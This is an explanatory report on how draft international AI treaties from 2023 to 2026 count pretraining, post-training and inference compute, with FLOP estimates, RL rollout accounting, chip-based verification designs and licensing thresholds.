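# How draft international AI treaties treat post-training and inference compute, 2023 to 2026

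## Pretraining, post-training and inference, and what a treaty can do with each

Draft international AI treaties are proposed agreements between states that would restrict the development of advanced AI, mostly by limiting the computing power used to build it. Researchers and campaign groups have published them since 2023, and none is in force. Most of the drafters fear that a sufficiently capable AI system could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, and they doubt that one country could prevent this alone, since a rival could keep developing the technology.

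Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that they would prefer to limit training according to what the trained system can do, but they use computing power as an available proxy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the proxy's practical advantages: outsiders can detect the buildings and electricity that large training runs need, governments can keep advanced chips from particular buyers, and people can count arithmetic operations.

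Governments have written almost none of these proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of the more detailed ones, including MIRI's draft, one by Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI and colleagues, and one by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, another campaigning non-profit. Koopmanschap and Barten work at the Existential Risk Observatory, which also campaigns on the subject. Ansari describes the international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation.

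Governments negotiated the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which places duties on "activities within the lifecycle" of AI systems but leaves most research and development before release outside its scope. It sets no compute threshold. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page showed one ratification, by the European Union. The convention needs five to enter into force.

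So the drafts have little earlier work to rely on, and each needs its own definition of "training". Writing that definition takes some knowledge of what the chips are doing.

### The three stages

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model produces useful output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers train models in stages.

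In pretraining, the first stage, developers train a model on billions or trillions of examples, such as text or pictures, adjusting its parameters so that it learns general patterns. A language model mostly learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but is awkward to use.

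Post-training is any training after pretraining that changes the model's parameters. Its two main forms are fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL). In fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. An example in the report is a general model trained further on radiological images. In RL, the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. The scores can come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code works or a mathematical answer is correct. With automatic checks, a developer can run enormous numbers of attempts without hiring anyone to judge them.

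Inference is running a trained model to get output. For example, when someone asks for a travel itinerary, the model writes one and its parameters don't change. Developers also run a good deal of inference for their own purposes, called internal inference. They use it to run coding agents, evaluate new models, and generate the attempts used in reinforcement learning.

In practice the stages overlap. Developers alternate between post-training and testing, and they keep fine-tuning models already on sale, so a "finished" model is often only the current version. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation during use, especially in reasoning models. Developers train these models to work through a problem at length before answering.

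### Counting the arithmetic

The size of a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Two rules of thumb are enough to estimate the total without monitoring the chips. Both use N, the number of active parameters, meaning those the model uses to process a given token. In some models, this is only part of the total number of parameters.

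To process a token, a model multiplies each active parameter by an incoming value and adds the result to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, or about 2N FLOP per token for a model with N active parameters. Generating text takes only this computation. Training adds a second, backward pass through the model to work out how each parameter should change. *sGPO* (2026), a paper on more efficient reinforcement learning, puts the backward pass at about 4N FLOP, which brings the total to about 6N FLOP per token trained on.

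Take a model with 100 billion active parameters. Pretraining it on 10 trillion tokens costs

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹¹ × 10³, or 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The developer would have to serve 30 billion such answers before inference had used as much computation as pretraining did. A popular product serves that many, but each answer uses very little computation, which is a problem for a treaty whose limits apply to single runs.

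Fine-tuning follows the same 6N rule as pretraining, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies it to both, but fine-tuning uses far fewer tokens. Fine-tuning the same model on a billion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, one ten-thousandth of what pretraining took. Whether a treaty covers that run depends on how it counts computation. Some drafts measure each run separately, which lets a developer keep improving a powerful model in small instalments. Others add the new computation to everything already spent on the model, giving a total of just over 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under that rule even a trivial later adjustment counts as a very large run, including when a hospital adapts an existing model to read scans.

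The estimates are approximate. *sGPO* notes that software overheads raise the actual compute used in training, and at one point it uses 12N per trained token where the textbook breakdown gives 6N, or 10N with an extra model in the loop. Thresholds usually differ by a factor of ten or more, so a factor-of-two error seldom matters unless a developer is close to a threshold.

### Inside a step of reinforcement learning

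Pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning consist entirely of training, because every token the model processes goes into an update. Reinforcement learning works differently. In a typical step of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, the model attempts a task several times, perhaps 16. Each attempt is called a rollout. A checker scores the rollouts, and the software compares each score with the group's average. The training program then goes back over the rollouts and adjusts the parameters slightly to make above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. The updated model then starts on the next batch of tasks.

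Producing the rollouts is inference. It costs 2N per token, and the parameters stay as they are while it happens. Only the update is training in the narrow sense. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) writes the cost of a step as a sum of the two:

FLOP per step = 2N × (tokens generated) + 6N × (tokens trained on).

Generating a token takes 2N FLOP and training on it takes 6N, so generation is a quarter of the total if the developer trains on every rollout. But developers often discard rollouts. If they train on one in eight, all of equal length, they use 16N to generate eight tokens and 6N to train on the one they keep, so generation is about 73% of the total. Generation and training use equal compute when the developer trains on one token in three.

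There are good reasons to discard rollouts. If all 16 attempts at a task succeed, or all 16 fail, no attempt is better than the group's average, so the group contributes nothing to the update. *Divergent Paths* (2026) measured a run in which this happened regularly. The run trained an 8.19-billion-parameter model on simulated retail customer service, in 50 batches of 20 tasks with 16 rollouts each, and dropped every group whose rollouts all earned the same score. The model processed 2.49 billion tokens in generating its rollouts and trained on 0.108 billion. By the formula, generation took about 4.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and the updates 5.3 × 10¹⁸, so generation made up 89% of the total.

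| Tokens trained on, for every 8 generated | Generation | Updates | Generation's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16N | 48N | 25% |
| 4 | 16N | 24N | 40% |
| 1 | 16N | 6N | 73% |
| 0.35 (the *Divergent Paths* run) | 16N | 2.1N | 89% |

That last figure comes from one small experiment, and its generation count includes the text the model reads as well as the text it writes, which adds up over a long conversation. Leading developers publish too little about their training for outsiders to place their runs in the table. Still, the example shows that a run's measured compute depends heavily on how a treaty defines it. The customer-service run would count as 5.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP under a treaty that counted only parameter updates, and as 4.6 × 10¹⁹, nearly nine times as much, under one that also counted the rollouts.

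Some set-ups add a third step, in which a frozen copy of the model, the reference model, processes each rollout again to help keep the new version from drifting too far from the old one. This uses another 2N of compute per token and also changes no parameters. In *sGPO*'s breakdown, a token that is fully trained on then takes 10N, of which 4N goes on generating it and processing it again. A draft that counts rollouts towards training therefore needs to cover this step explicitly as well, or it will miss a fifth of the total.

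Inference can also contribute to training less directly. The *sGPO* method has the model answer every question eight times before training starts, only to gather information about the questions, because generating takes less computation than training. *Reuse your FLOPs* accounts for a developer who samples solutions to a hard problem until one is correct, then trains on that solution; if this takes R attempts, the developer uses computation for all R. In distillation, developers train a smaller "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". With a teacher ten times the student's size, each token takes 20 units of computation to generate and 6 to train on, so more than three quarters of the computation is the teacher's inference. The teacher may have generated the text months earlier, on another company's machines, for someone who never mentioned training.

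A workable definition of covered training, the training that a draft counts towards its limits, has to fall somewhere between two positions that are about equally hard to defend. One is that rollouts inside an RL run have nothing to do with training, and the other is that every sentence a model has written counts as training if another model later learns from it.

### Total computation and speed

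"Compute" can mean an amount of arithmetic, the rate at which chips perform it, or the chips themselves. Treaty drafts set limits on the first two, and Koopmanschap and Barten allow for a compute threshold expressed as either a total, in FLOP, or a processing speed, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

Speed is measured against NVIDIA's H100 chip, which performs about 990 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. MIRI's *International Agreement* relates speed to total compute with the example of 16 H100s, which would need around a week for a run of 10²² FLOP. This assumes the chips work at full 16-bit speed throughout (10²² divided by 1.6 × 10¹⁶ is about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days). Real training runs often reach less than half of a chip's peak speed, and at 40% the same run would take 18 days.

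The United States used both measures in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and also covered computing clusters that exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second and had fast enough networking. A cluster at the speed threshold, about 100,000 H100s, could in theory reach the training threshold in 10⁶ seconds, or under twelve days.

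A limit on total compute restricts the size of a single run. It does not restrict how quickly the developer reaches that size, how many smaller runs it carries out, or how much inference it performs. To enforce the limit, an inspector needs a record of what the chips computed, for which model, and what computation had already gone into that model elsewhere.

An inspector can check a limit on speed without such a history, by counting chips and looking up their specifications. But the limit applies to whatever the chips are doing, so it restricts inference as well as training, whether or not its drafters had inference in mind. Suppose a treaty capped each facility at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 100 H100s. Running at full speed for a year, a facility could still complete a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure MIRI gives for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025.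 The cap would delay that run but not forbid it. The same facility could generate at most 500,000 tokens a second from the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, even if it did nothing but answer customers' questions.

Total compute is an odd measure for inference anyway. A training run has a final total because it ends, but a deployed model keeps using compute for as long as it stays in service. A FLOP limit on inference would therefore need a time period, such as a month, which would make it a limit on average computing speed.

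### Prohibit, license, monitor or leave free

Once a draft has defined an activity and how to measure it, it can prohibit the activity above a threshold, license it, monitor it or leave it free. Under licensing, a developer needs permission first, and an authority may attach conditions or refuse. Under monitoring, the developer can go ahead but must declare the work or admit inspectors. Drafts often combine these options by size. MIRI's draft prohibits training above one level, monitors it above a lower one and leaves small runs free.

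Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven provide for on-site inspectors, four require an authority's approval before training begins, and two license developers or users. Licensing demands more of the authority than a prohibition does, because the authority must judge whether a proposed run is safe, using methods that are still immature, rather than only check whether a number exceeds a threshold.

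Pretraining is the easiest stage to prohibit because the runs are few, take weeks or months, and occupy buildings that a satellite can photograph. Post-training is harder to prohibit because the same operation can make a model more dangerous, make it safer or teach it a company's house style, and it often uses too little computation to stand out. Prohibiting inference outright would mean switching off products that almost a billion people were already using when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern inference, finds that every existing threshold regime attaches its duties to training computation and none to inference. It also cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who describe four ways a developer could reach frontier capabilities while staying under a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model, reusing components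 of existing models, expanding an existing model, or using an unusually large amount of computation for inference.

A treaty that sets no limit on inference still has to send inspectors to data centres used only for inference, to confirm that they are not training models. A data centre that serves customers all day could train a model at night, and Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis rests on the principle that any computing capacity sufficient to break an agreement must be under control. Specialists use the term "chip-use verification" for any method of showing inspectors what kind of work particular chips are doing, and "inference-only verification" for checking that a data centre runs approved, already trained models and trains nothing new.

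Rollouts make this check less reliable. The chips that generate them do the same work as chips that serve public users, and they can be in a different building from the chips that update the model. An inspector could therefore confirm that a data centre runs only inference even though most of the computation in a prohibited RL run takes place there. To detect the run, the inspector would have to find out where the output goes.

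## 2023: the first treaty drafts and the first verification design

The first treaty drafts appeared in 2023, before reasoning models, when developers made models more capable mostly by training bigger ones on more data. Tolga Bilge and others published a blueprint called the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC). In November, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) set out a complete text in numbered articles, and Anthony Aguirre posted the first version of an essay on limiting AI. In March, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) had already proposed a method for checking such limits, in which chips could keep records that inspectors would use to determine which models the chips had trained.

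### Why the drafters counted training

Shavit gives the arguments for counting training compute and their weak points. Many recent advances had come from larger models or more training data, and both use more compute. Some abilities, such as reasoning in written steps, seemed to appear only in the largest models. AI companies were also spending more and more on chips, which suggested they expected the trend to continue. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals published since 2023, describes a training compute threshold as a first filter that picks out models that may be dangerous and leaves closer examination to other methods.

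In 2023 it made little difference whether "training compute" included post-training, because fine-tuning took so little computation compared with pretraining that the total was almost the same either way. When Koopmanschap and Barten tabulated the thresholds in eight proposals in 2026, they needed separate rows for total training, post-training and processing speed. The two treaty drafts of 2023 set thresholds only for total training.

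Shavit acknowledged that compute was an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities. Researchers disagreed intensely about how long scale would continue to matter, and a developer could often achieve one narrow capability with far less compute. The known relationships between compute and performance could not reliably predict what a new model would be able to do.

### The global compute cap

Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, and Wasil, an independent researcher, proposed two compute thresholds. States would prohibit AI systems above a Moratorium Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. For systems between a Danger Threshold of 10²¹ FLOP and the Moratorium Threshold, developers and users would have to show that they were following safeguards, such as information security rules and outside audits.

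These thresholds are low. By Shavit's figures, OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, DeepMind's Chinchilla (2022) 5.8 × 10²³ and Google's PaLM (2022) 2.6 × 10²⁴. PaLM therefore already exceeded the Moratorium Threshold when it was drafted, and GPT-3 had used more than three hundred times the Danger Threshold. A single H100 at full speed would reach the Danger Threshold in under twelve days. The American executive order set its reporting threshold a hundred times higher than the Moratorium Threshold.

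Article I defines "compute" broadly enough to include inference, as the resources "used to train, validate, deploy, and run artificial intelligence algorithms and models". Article II, however, sets the cap's two thresholds by the "compute required to develop" a system. Answering customers' questions is not part of developing a model, so the compute used for it would not count toward either threshold.

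Miotti and Wasil do restrict running a model, but they base the restrictions on how much computation went into making it. Article II prohibits the deployment, transfer, possession and use of any system above the Moratorium Threshold, and it requires safeguards from anyone who uses a system above the Danger Threshold. A company that built a model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP could run it on every chip it owned, provided it kept to the safeguards, while a company that used 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP could not run its model at all, or even keep a copy.

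Article IV adds emergency plans, which states would have to test regularly. Examples include stopping a training run before or immediately after it crosses the Moratorium Threshold, and withdrawing access through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. Neither measure limits the volume of inference outside emergencies.

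Whether post-training counts depends on the word "develop", which no article defines. "Develop" is broader than "train", and the definition of compute includes validation, so the natural reading covers fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and its rollouts. The thresholds also apply to systems and don't mention separate runs, so a developer could hardly avoid the cap by calling the last stage of a large project a new, small one.

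The word "required" is a bigger problem. If a wasteful developer uses 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to build a model that a better team could have built with 8 × 10²³, the text does not specify which figure applies. The text is also unclear on whether failed experiments count, or the output of a teacher model in distillation. Article I also defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, although developers commonly train in 16-bit format. Read literally, this definition would exclude much of the arithmetic in a large run. Miotti and Wasil almost certainly did not intend that, and one added sentence would fix the definition.

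Article III calls the thresholds "imperfect proxies" and provides for a review in Geneva at least once a year, because dangerous systems will need less computation as methods improve. It lists the discovery of new prompting techniques among these improvements. Prompting means giving instructions to a finished model, so a better technique improves the model's output during inference without adding to its training compute. The draft therefore already recognised that a model could become more capable without further training.

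The remedy was to lower the training threshold. This works well enough for new models but is awkward for old ones, since each reduction would make it illegal to possess some models that people already had. A state can order a company to shut down an API, but it cannot easily recover downloaded copies of a model, and Shavit notes that people can copy a model's parameters undetectably.

Article II also prohibits human-level AI and superintelligence, even if they are built with less computation than the cap, but the draft gives no test for recognising such systems. Article XI lets states add national rules based on other criteria, including benchmark results and dangerous capabilities.

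### A joint laboratory above the line

Miotti and Wasil list TAISC as a source of their principles, alongside the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to a review by Scholefield and colleagues, TAISC would allow only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory to develop models above 10²³ FLOP and would ban all development above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The laboratory would also research how to make AI systems safe. The review treats both figures as thresholds on training compute.

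| Computation used to build the model | Models of the time | Miotti and Wasil | TAISC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ to 10²³ FLOP | | Allowed with safeguards | Below the lowest threshold |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | GPT-3, Chinchilla | Allowed with safeguards | Joint laboratory only |
| 10²⁴ to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | PaLM | Prohibited | Joint laboratory only |
| Above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | | Prohibited | Prohibited |

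Each draft permits some training that the other prohibits. A private company could train another GPT-3 under Miotti and Wasil's treaty but not under TAISC, while only TAISC would let anyone train another PaLM.

The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* asked for similar measures in general terms: thresholds on the compute "used to train any given AI model", a procedure for lowering them, and a joint safety laboratory. Because this wording counts compute per model, later fine-tuning would naturally add to the total. The signatories also wanted people to have API access to safe models, to reduce the incentive to race, so they regarded running an approved model as a benefit to share. One reader asked whether "threshold" meant a maximum that nobody could exceed, and another replied that they read it that way too.

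When Wasil posted the compute cap draft online, the most substantial objection concerned the joint laboratory. Miotti and Wasil had proposed a similar body in a separate policy paper, a Multinational AGI Consortium that could work above 10²⁴ FLOP. A commenter noticed that the treaty did not mention this exemption and argued that it should stay out. The commenter reasoned that a cap is needed because nobody knows how to build systems above it safely, and that this applies to an international laboratory as much as to a company. If exceeding the cap were safe, countries would want to do so for their own projects. The commenter also thought that people would more readily accept a cap with no exceptions than one that a favoured group could exceed.

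The strength of this argument depends on the danger in question. A single well-guarded laboratory offers better protection against theft and criminal misuse than several competing companies. Who builds a system matters little to whether it escapes human control, although a builder with no competitors can at least go slowly. The treaty text doesn't fully resolve the matter. It contains no exemption, but Article VI would make a future agency responsible for research on highly powerful systems, and would allow the moratorium to end once there was compelling evidence that the agency could build human-level AI safely. The agency might find it hard to gather that evidence from smaller models alone.

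The same commenter pointed out that states would have to declare "large concentrations" of advanced hardware, a phrase the draft does not define. "Advanced hardware" means chips that can build a system above the Danger Threshold, which a single H100 can do in twelve days. Whether the duty covers a university department or only a large data centre therefore depends entirely on what counts as a large concentration. Another comment questioned the promise to share AI's benefits globally, which might put some countries off signing. None of these objections concerned the definition of training.

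### Tracing a model back to its training run

Article V would require states to accept checks that declared hardware was not being used to develop prohibited systems, but it provides no method for the checks. Shavit's design was intended for this kind of problem, where a developer wants to appear compliant but may be cheating, perhaps with a government's help.

The design relies on software built into each chip. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split its parameters, or weights, into pieces called shards and put one on each chip. The shards change throughout training. At random moments, the software would briefly freeze the chip, copy its shard to the developer's own storage and compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The chip would keep the hash where only that software could write, or send it to a server that the inspectors trusted.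 The timing has to be random because a developer who knew when the next copy was due could load a harmless model just beforehand.

For each run, the developer would keep a training transcript containing the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved during training. At first the inspectors would receive only hashes of these records. They would then choose some chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, check for tampering, and read the hashes of weight snapshots stored on them. For each snapshot, the developer would have to produce the transcript of the run it came from.

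The obvious way to cheat is to submit a false transcript, and repeating the whole run to expose one would take as much computation as the original. The inspectors would instead repeat a few short segments. Starting from one checkpoint, they would train on the recorded data for the recorded number of steps and check whether the result was close to the next checkpoint. They would not require an exact match, because hardware introduces small errors that build up. To keep the developer's data and weights secret, they would use a neutral set of chips that was cut off from the outside world and reported only a pass or a failure.

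This part of the design was furthest from working. It adapts proof of learning, which lets developers prove that they trained a particular model. Researchers had already found ways to fool the existing versions, and Shavit's version has to withstand a stronger opponent, who knows the true history of the training run and may be willing to use more computation on the forgery than on the run. Shavit left a provably secure method as an open problem. Inspectors would have one advantage, because a developer has to commit to a transcript before learning which tests the inspectors will apply.

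### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors need to find only one incriminating chip. If a run takes H FLOP, a chip performs a FLOP per day, the run lasts T days and the developer owns C chips, then the run occupies H/(aT) of them. With f snapshots per chip per day, the chance that a randomly chosen chip both took part and holds a snapshot is

q = H/(aTC) × (1 − e^(−fT)).

A developer with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, Miotti and Wasil's limit, in 30 days on about 386 of them if the chips trained at full speed, as Shavit assumes. Shavit also assumes that each chip stores a snapshot every ten days on average, so 95% of the 386 would hold at least one after 30 days. The chance q that inspecting one randomly chosen chip reveals the run is therefore 0.00386 × 0.95, or about 0.0037. The chance of missing the run in s inspections is (1 − q)^s, and reducing it to 10% takes about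 630 inspections a month, or 7,600 a year.

Using fewer chips for longer hardly helps a violator avoid detection. Even a run a hundred times longer reduces the chance of detection by less than 5%, because inspectors make more visits while it lasts.

Low thresholds are a bigger problem because smaller runs take more inspections to catch. Shavit estimated that catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world would take 232,000 inspections a year, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. By the same arithmetic, a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would require around 2,300 inspectors, and TAISC's lower threshold of 10²³ around 23,000.

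Even these figures are optimistic. A snapshot proves a violation only if the chip took it after the run had passed the limit, so the guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the permitted size. Inspectors can close that gap by planning their inspections around half the limit, but this doubles the number of inspections they need.

Shavit's design depends on knowing who owns the chips. He proposed an international register to track each chip from the factory, which looked feasible because fewer than two dozen plants could make suitable chips. But hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use, and many lacked the necessary security features. Scientists also use the same chips for work such as climate modelling, which could not easily be distinguished from training. Some chips would need an exemption, and the guarantee would not cover them.

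### What the design does with fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and inference

Shavit excluded fine-tuning and the training of small models from the design's aims, while accepting that both could cause serious harm. People can fine-tune a model on a few consumer graphics cards, so a government could enforce rules against this only by monitoring private citizens' computers, which Shavit considered unacceptable.

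On the monitored chips, though, the record-keeping would extend to fine-tuning. Inspectors cannot tell from a shard alone whether it came from a large or small run, so developers would have to keep a transcript for every run on any chip that inspectors might sample. Shavit also proposed that every run begin from random weights, generated in a way that inspectors could reproduce, to stop developers from reporting one long run as a series of short ones, each starting where the last had ended.

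Under a strict version of the rule, a developer would have to present fine-tuning as a continuation of the original training run, and the compute used for both would count towards one total. A company that trained the original model itself could comply, but a hospital adapting a downloaded model could not, because it would have no transcript of the pretraining.

A transcript would let inspectors check what fraction of the training steps used reinforcement learning (RL). Shavit gives the example of a rule under which models given more than a certain amount of RL for writing code could not then be trained beyond an agreed score on certain tests. The idea of treating RL separately therefore existed by March 2023, although neither of that year's treaty drafts attached a number to it.

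RL also weakens one of the safeguards against forged transcripts. Shavit suggested that developers record a hash of their settings and training data before a run began, so that nobody could later invent data to fit a snapshot. Pretraining data already exists before the run, but in RL the model generates rollouts during training, and Shavit saw no obvious way to commit to them in advance.

In a footnote, Shavit treats chips that only run models as an easy case. These chips could also save snapshots, and the developer could show in the same way which training run had produced the weights. The method would not limit how much the chips were used. It would still help somewhat in detecting the rollouts of a hidden RL run, because a chip producing them holds successive versions of a model that is still in training, and the developer would have trouble matching these to any finished, declared model.

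The snapshots show which model a chip was running but not how many tokens it produced. For an RL run, inspectors would have to work out the total from the transcript, which lists the data the model trained on. In the customer-service experiment described earlier, roughly 85% of the computation went on tokens that the model never trained on. None of that computation would appear in a transcript unless the rules also required developers to keep discarded rollouts.

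## 2024: fine-tuning enters the texts and inference is set aside

Of three texts published between August and November 2024, only *A Narrow Path* has a separate rule for further training of existing models, and none sets a limit specifically on inference. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), published in August, surveys ways to catch a state that breaks an agreement on AI. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*, published in October, is a plan for policymakers that includes a licensing system. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), published in November, covers verification at much greater length than the August paper.

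### Two violations to detect

Wasil had co-written the 2023 compute cap, which required states to accept checks but gave no method for them. The new paper describes ten methods for detecting unauthorised development, such as a training run that exceeds a FLOP threshold or has no licence, and unauthorised data centres, which have more computing capacity or faster networking than the agreement allows.

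Wasil and colleagues leave the detection of unauthorised inference to future research. Their examples concern what people use AI for rather than how much they use it. States might agree to keep AI out of nuclear systems, military research, or AI research "that could trigger uncontrolled AI development". The last example is a kind of internal inference, so even before reasoning models appeared, they had considered that running a model might need restricting because it could speed up the development of the next one.

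They say nothing specific about post-training. They describe FLOP as a measure of the computation used to train a system, without separating the stages of training, and put the largest systems of 2024 at about 10²⁵ FLOP. They mention that an agreement could restrict the data or algorithms used in training. A rule about algorithms could cover RL even if it used little compute, but they don't develop the idea.

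Five of the ten methods need no permission from the suspected state: satellite and other remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Apart from whistleblowers, these mostly find chips and buildings. Energy monitoring goes a little further, because analysts could convert the electricity a data centre receives into a rough number of operations. Suppose the site has 10,000 H100s that run at full speed for 30 days. They perform

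10⁴ × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 2.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The analysts would know from the monthly total that the site could have completed one of the largest training runs of 2024, but not whether it had done so or had spent the month answering customers' questions. The fine-tuning run in the earlier example, at 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, would be about 1/43,000 of the total.

The other methods need cooperation. Inspectors could visit chip factories, and chips could report their own location. Inspectors could also visit data centres to read activity logs, of the kind Shavit proposed, and confirm that the chips had run only licensed code. Others could visit developers to read training transcripts and interview staff. The data-centre and developer visits could reveal a fine-tuning or RL run, as could chip-based reporting, in which a chip's low-level software sends a notification when the chip does forbidden work.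 Wasil and colleagues cite as a precedent a line of NVIDIA graphics cards that could detect when their owners were mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. However, mining repeats one known calculation, while training and inference share much of their arithmetic, so a chip would find those two harder to tell apart. A determined state could also modify the software.

An agreement that limited post-training would therefore have to rely mainly on the most intrusive verification methods. Satellite images and customs forms could be much more useful for verifying a limit on the size of data centres.

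### Three licences and two prohibitions

Andrea Miotti and Tolga Bilge, who had worked on separate treaty drafts in 2023, wrote *A Narrow Path* together with Dave Kasten and James Newport. The plan's first phase is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, through national regulators and an international treaty. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a short brief for governments, sets out a system of three licences:

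- A training licence, for developers who train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. They must present plans for reducing risks, including procedures for shutting a system down.
- A compute licence, for cloud providers and data centres that operate above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. They must track their hardware and check who their customers are.
- An application licence, for developers who build on a model that already has a licence.

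Koopmanschap and Barten list the same two licensing figures for *A Narrow Path*, and two higher thresholds above which the activity is prohibited. They cite an April 2025 edition, so the higher thresholds may come from a revision.

| | Total training compute | Speed | Speed in H100-equivalents | Time to reach the total at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence required | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | about 100 | 3.2 years |
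| Prohibited | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | about 10,100 | 3.2 years |

In both rows the total is 10⁸ times the speed. A data centre just under the licensing speed would therefore need 10⁸ seconds, or a little over three years, to reach the licensing total with its chips always at full speed, and about eight years at a more realistic 40%. Whether or not the drafters planned it, each speed threshold supports the total beside it, because a small site working alone would take years to complete a large run.

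These thresholds are far more permissive than those of 2023. The prohibition threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP is a thousand times Miotti and Wasil's and forty times the one in Bilge's blueprint. Wasil and colleagues estimate that it is also a hundred times the compute of the largest systems of 2024, so it would not have banned any existing model. The licensing threshold is roughly the amount of compute the leading developers were already using.

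The application licence, which had no equivalent in the 2023 drafts, requires a developer who modifies a licensed model to apply again. Approval is automatic if the modification brings no significant gain in capability. In a version of the brief for the United States, ControlAI adds that the new submission must be substantially similar to one that already has a licence, and that the developer would still need any sector-specific approval. Koopmanschap and Barten's table has a "Yes" in place of a post-training threshold, and their footnote explains that a modification triggers the licence if it increases capability, however much computation it uses.

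This avoids having to choose between measuring fine-tuning compute alone and adding it to all the compute already used on the model. A hospital that adapts a licensed model to read scans would not be responsible for the original pretraining. A company that used RL to make the same model much better at breaking into computers would still be covered by the rule, even if the training took little compute.

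However, ControlAI's briefs include no test for what counts as a significant gain. The hospital's model has become much better at reading scans, as intended, and a cautious official might well call that significant. And because developers can measure an improvement only after they have made it, a regulator who wants to decide beforehand must rely on a prediction.

The rule also applies only to models that are already licensed. It would not cover a model pretrained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold for a training licence. Another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training would take the model past 10²⁵, and it would then need a training licence if the regulator adds the two amounts together. The text suggests it would, because the threshold applies to models rather than training runs. A brief but effective round of RL would keep the total below the threshold, so the model would still not need a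 licence.

According to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and his co-authors preferred training compute to the number of parameters because regulators can monitor it more easily, but seemed to find the amount and quality of training data more promising and left these measures for later work. A measure of data quality might have suited post-training better, since a small, well-chosen set of examples can change a model a great deal, but there is no agreed way to measure data quality.

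### What the speed limits and prohibitions would do to inference

A company that only served other developers' models would need a compute licence as soon as it had about 100 H100s, which Koopmanschap and Barten say would fit in a twelve-metre container. The licence would require it to track its chips and identify its customers, but would not limit how much inference it ran.

The prohibition at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s does limit inference. At that speed, the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples could generate at most 50 million tokens a second, or 4.3 billion 1,000-token answers a day. Real output would be much lower, because chips seldom run near peak speed when generating text, and reasoning models write many more tokens per answer.

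How much this matters depends on whether the cap applies to a data centre or to a company. If it applies to each data centre, a company that needs 50,000 H100s for its customers can put them in five buildings. Splitting them up has little effect on inference, since a few chips in one building can produce an answer without using the others. It hampers pretraining more, because the chips must keep exchanging updates. The cap would then mostly restrict pretraining, although it applies equally to inference. RL would fall in between, since a developer can spread the rollouts over many buildings and only has to combine the results for the updates. If the cap covered everything a company owned, it would limit how many people could use a model.

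*A Narrow Path* also restricts what people may do with a running model. ControlAI's list of prohibited capabilities applies even below the compute thresholds and includes a rule that AI systems "should not improve or develop other AI systems". Taken literally, this would prohibit distillation, where a teacher model generates the student's training data. It would also prohibit using one model to score another's rollouts, or a coding agent to write training software. These are all forms of internal inference that a developer could run on a few chips.

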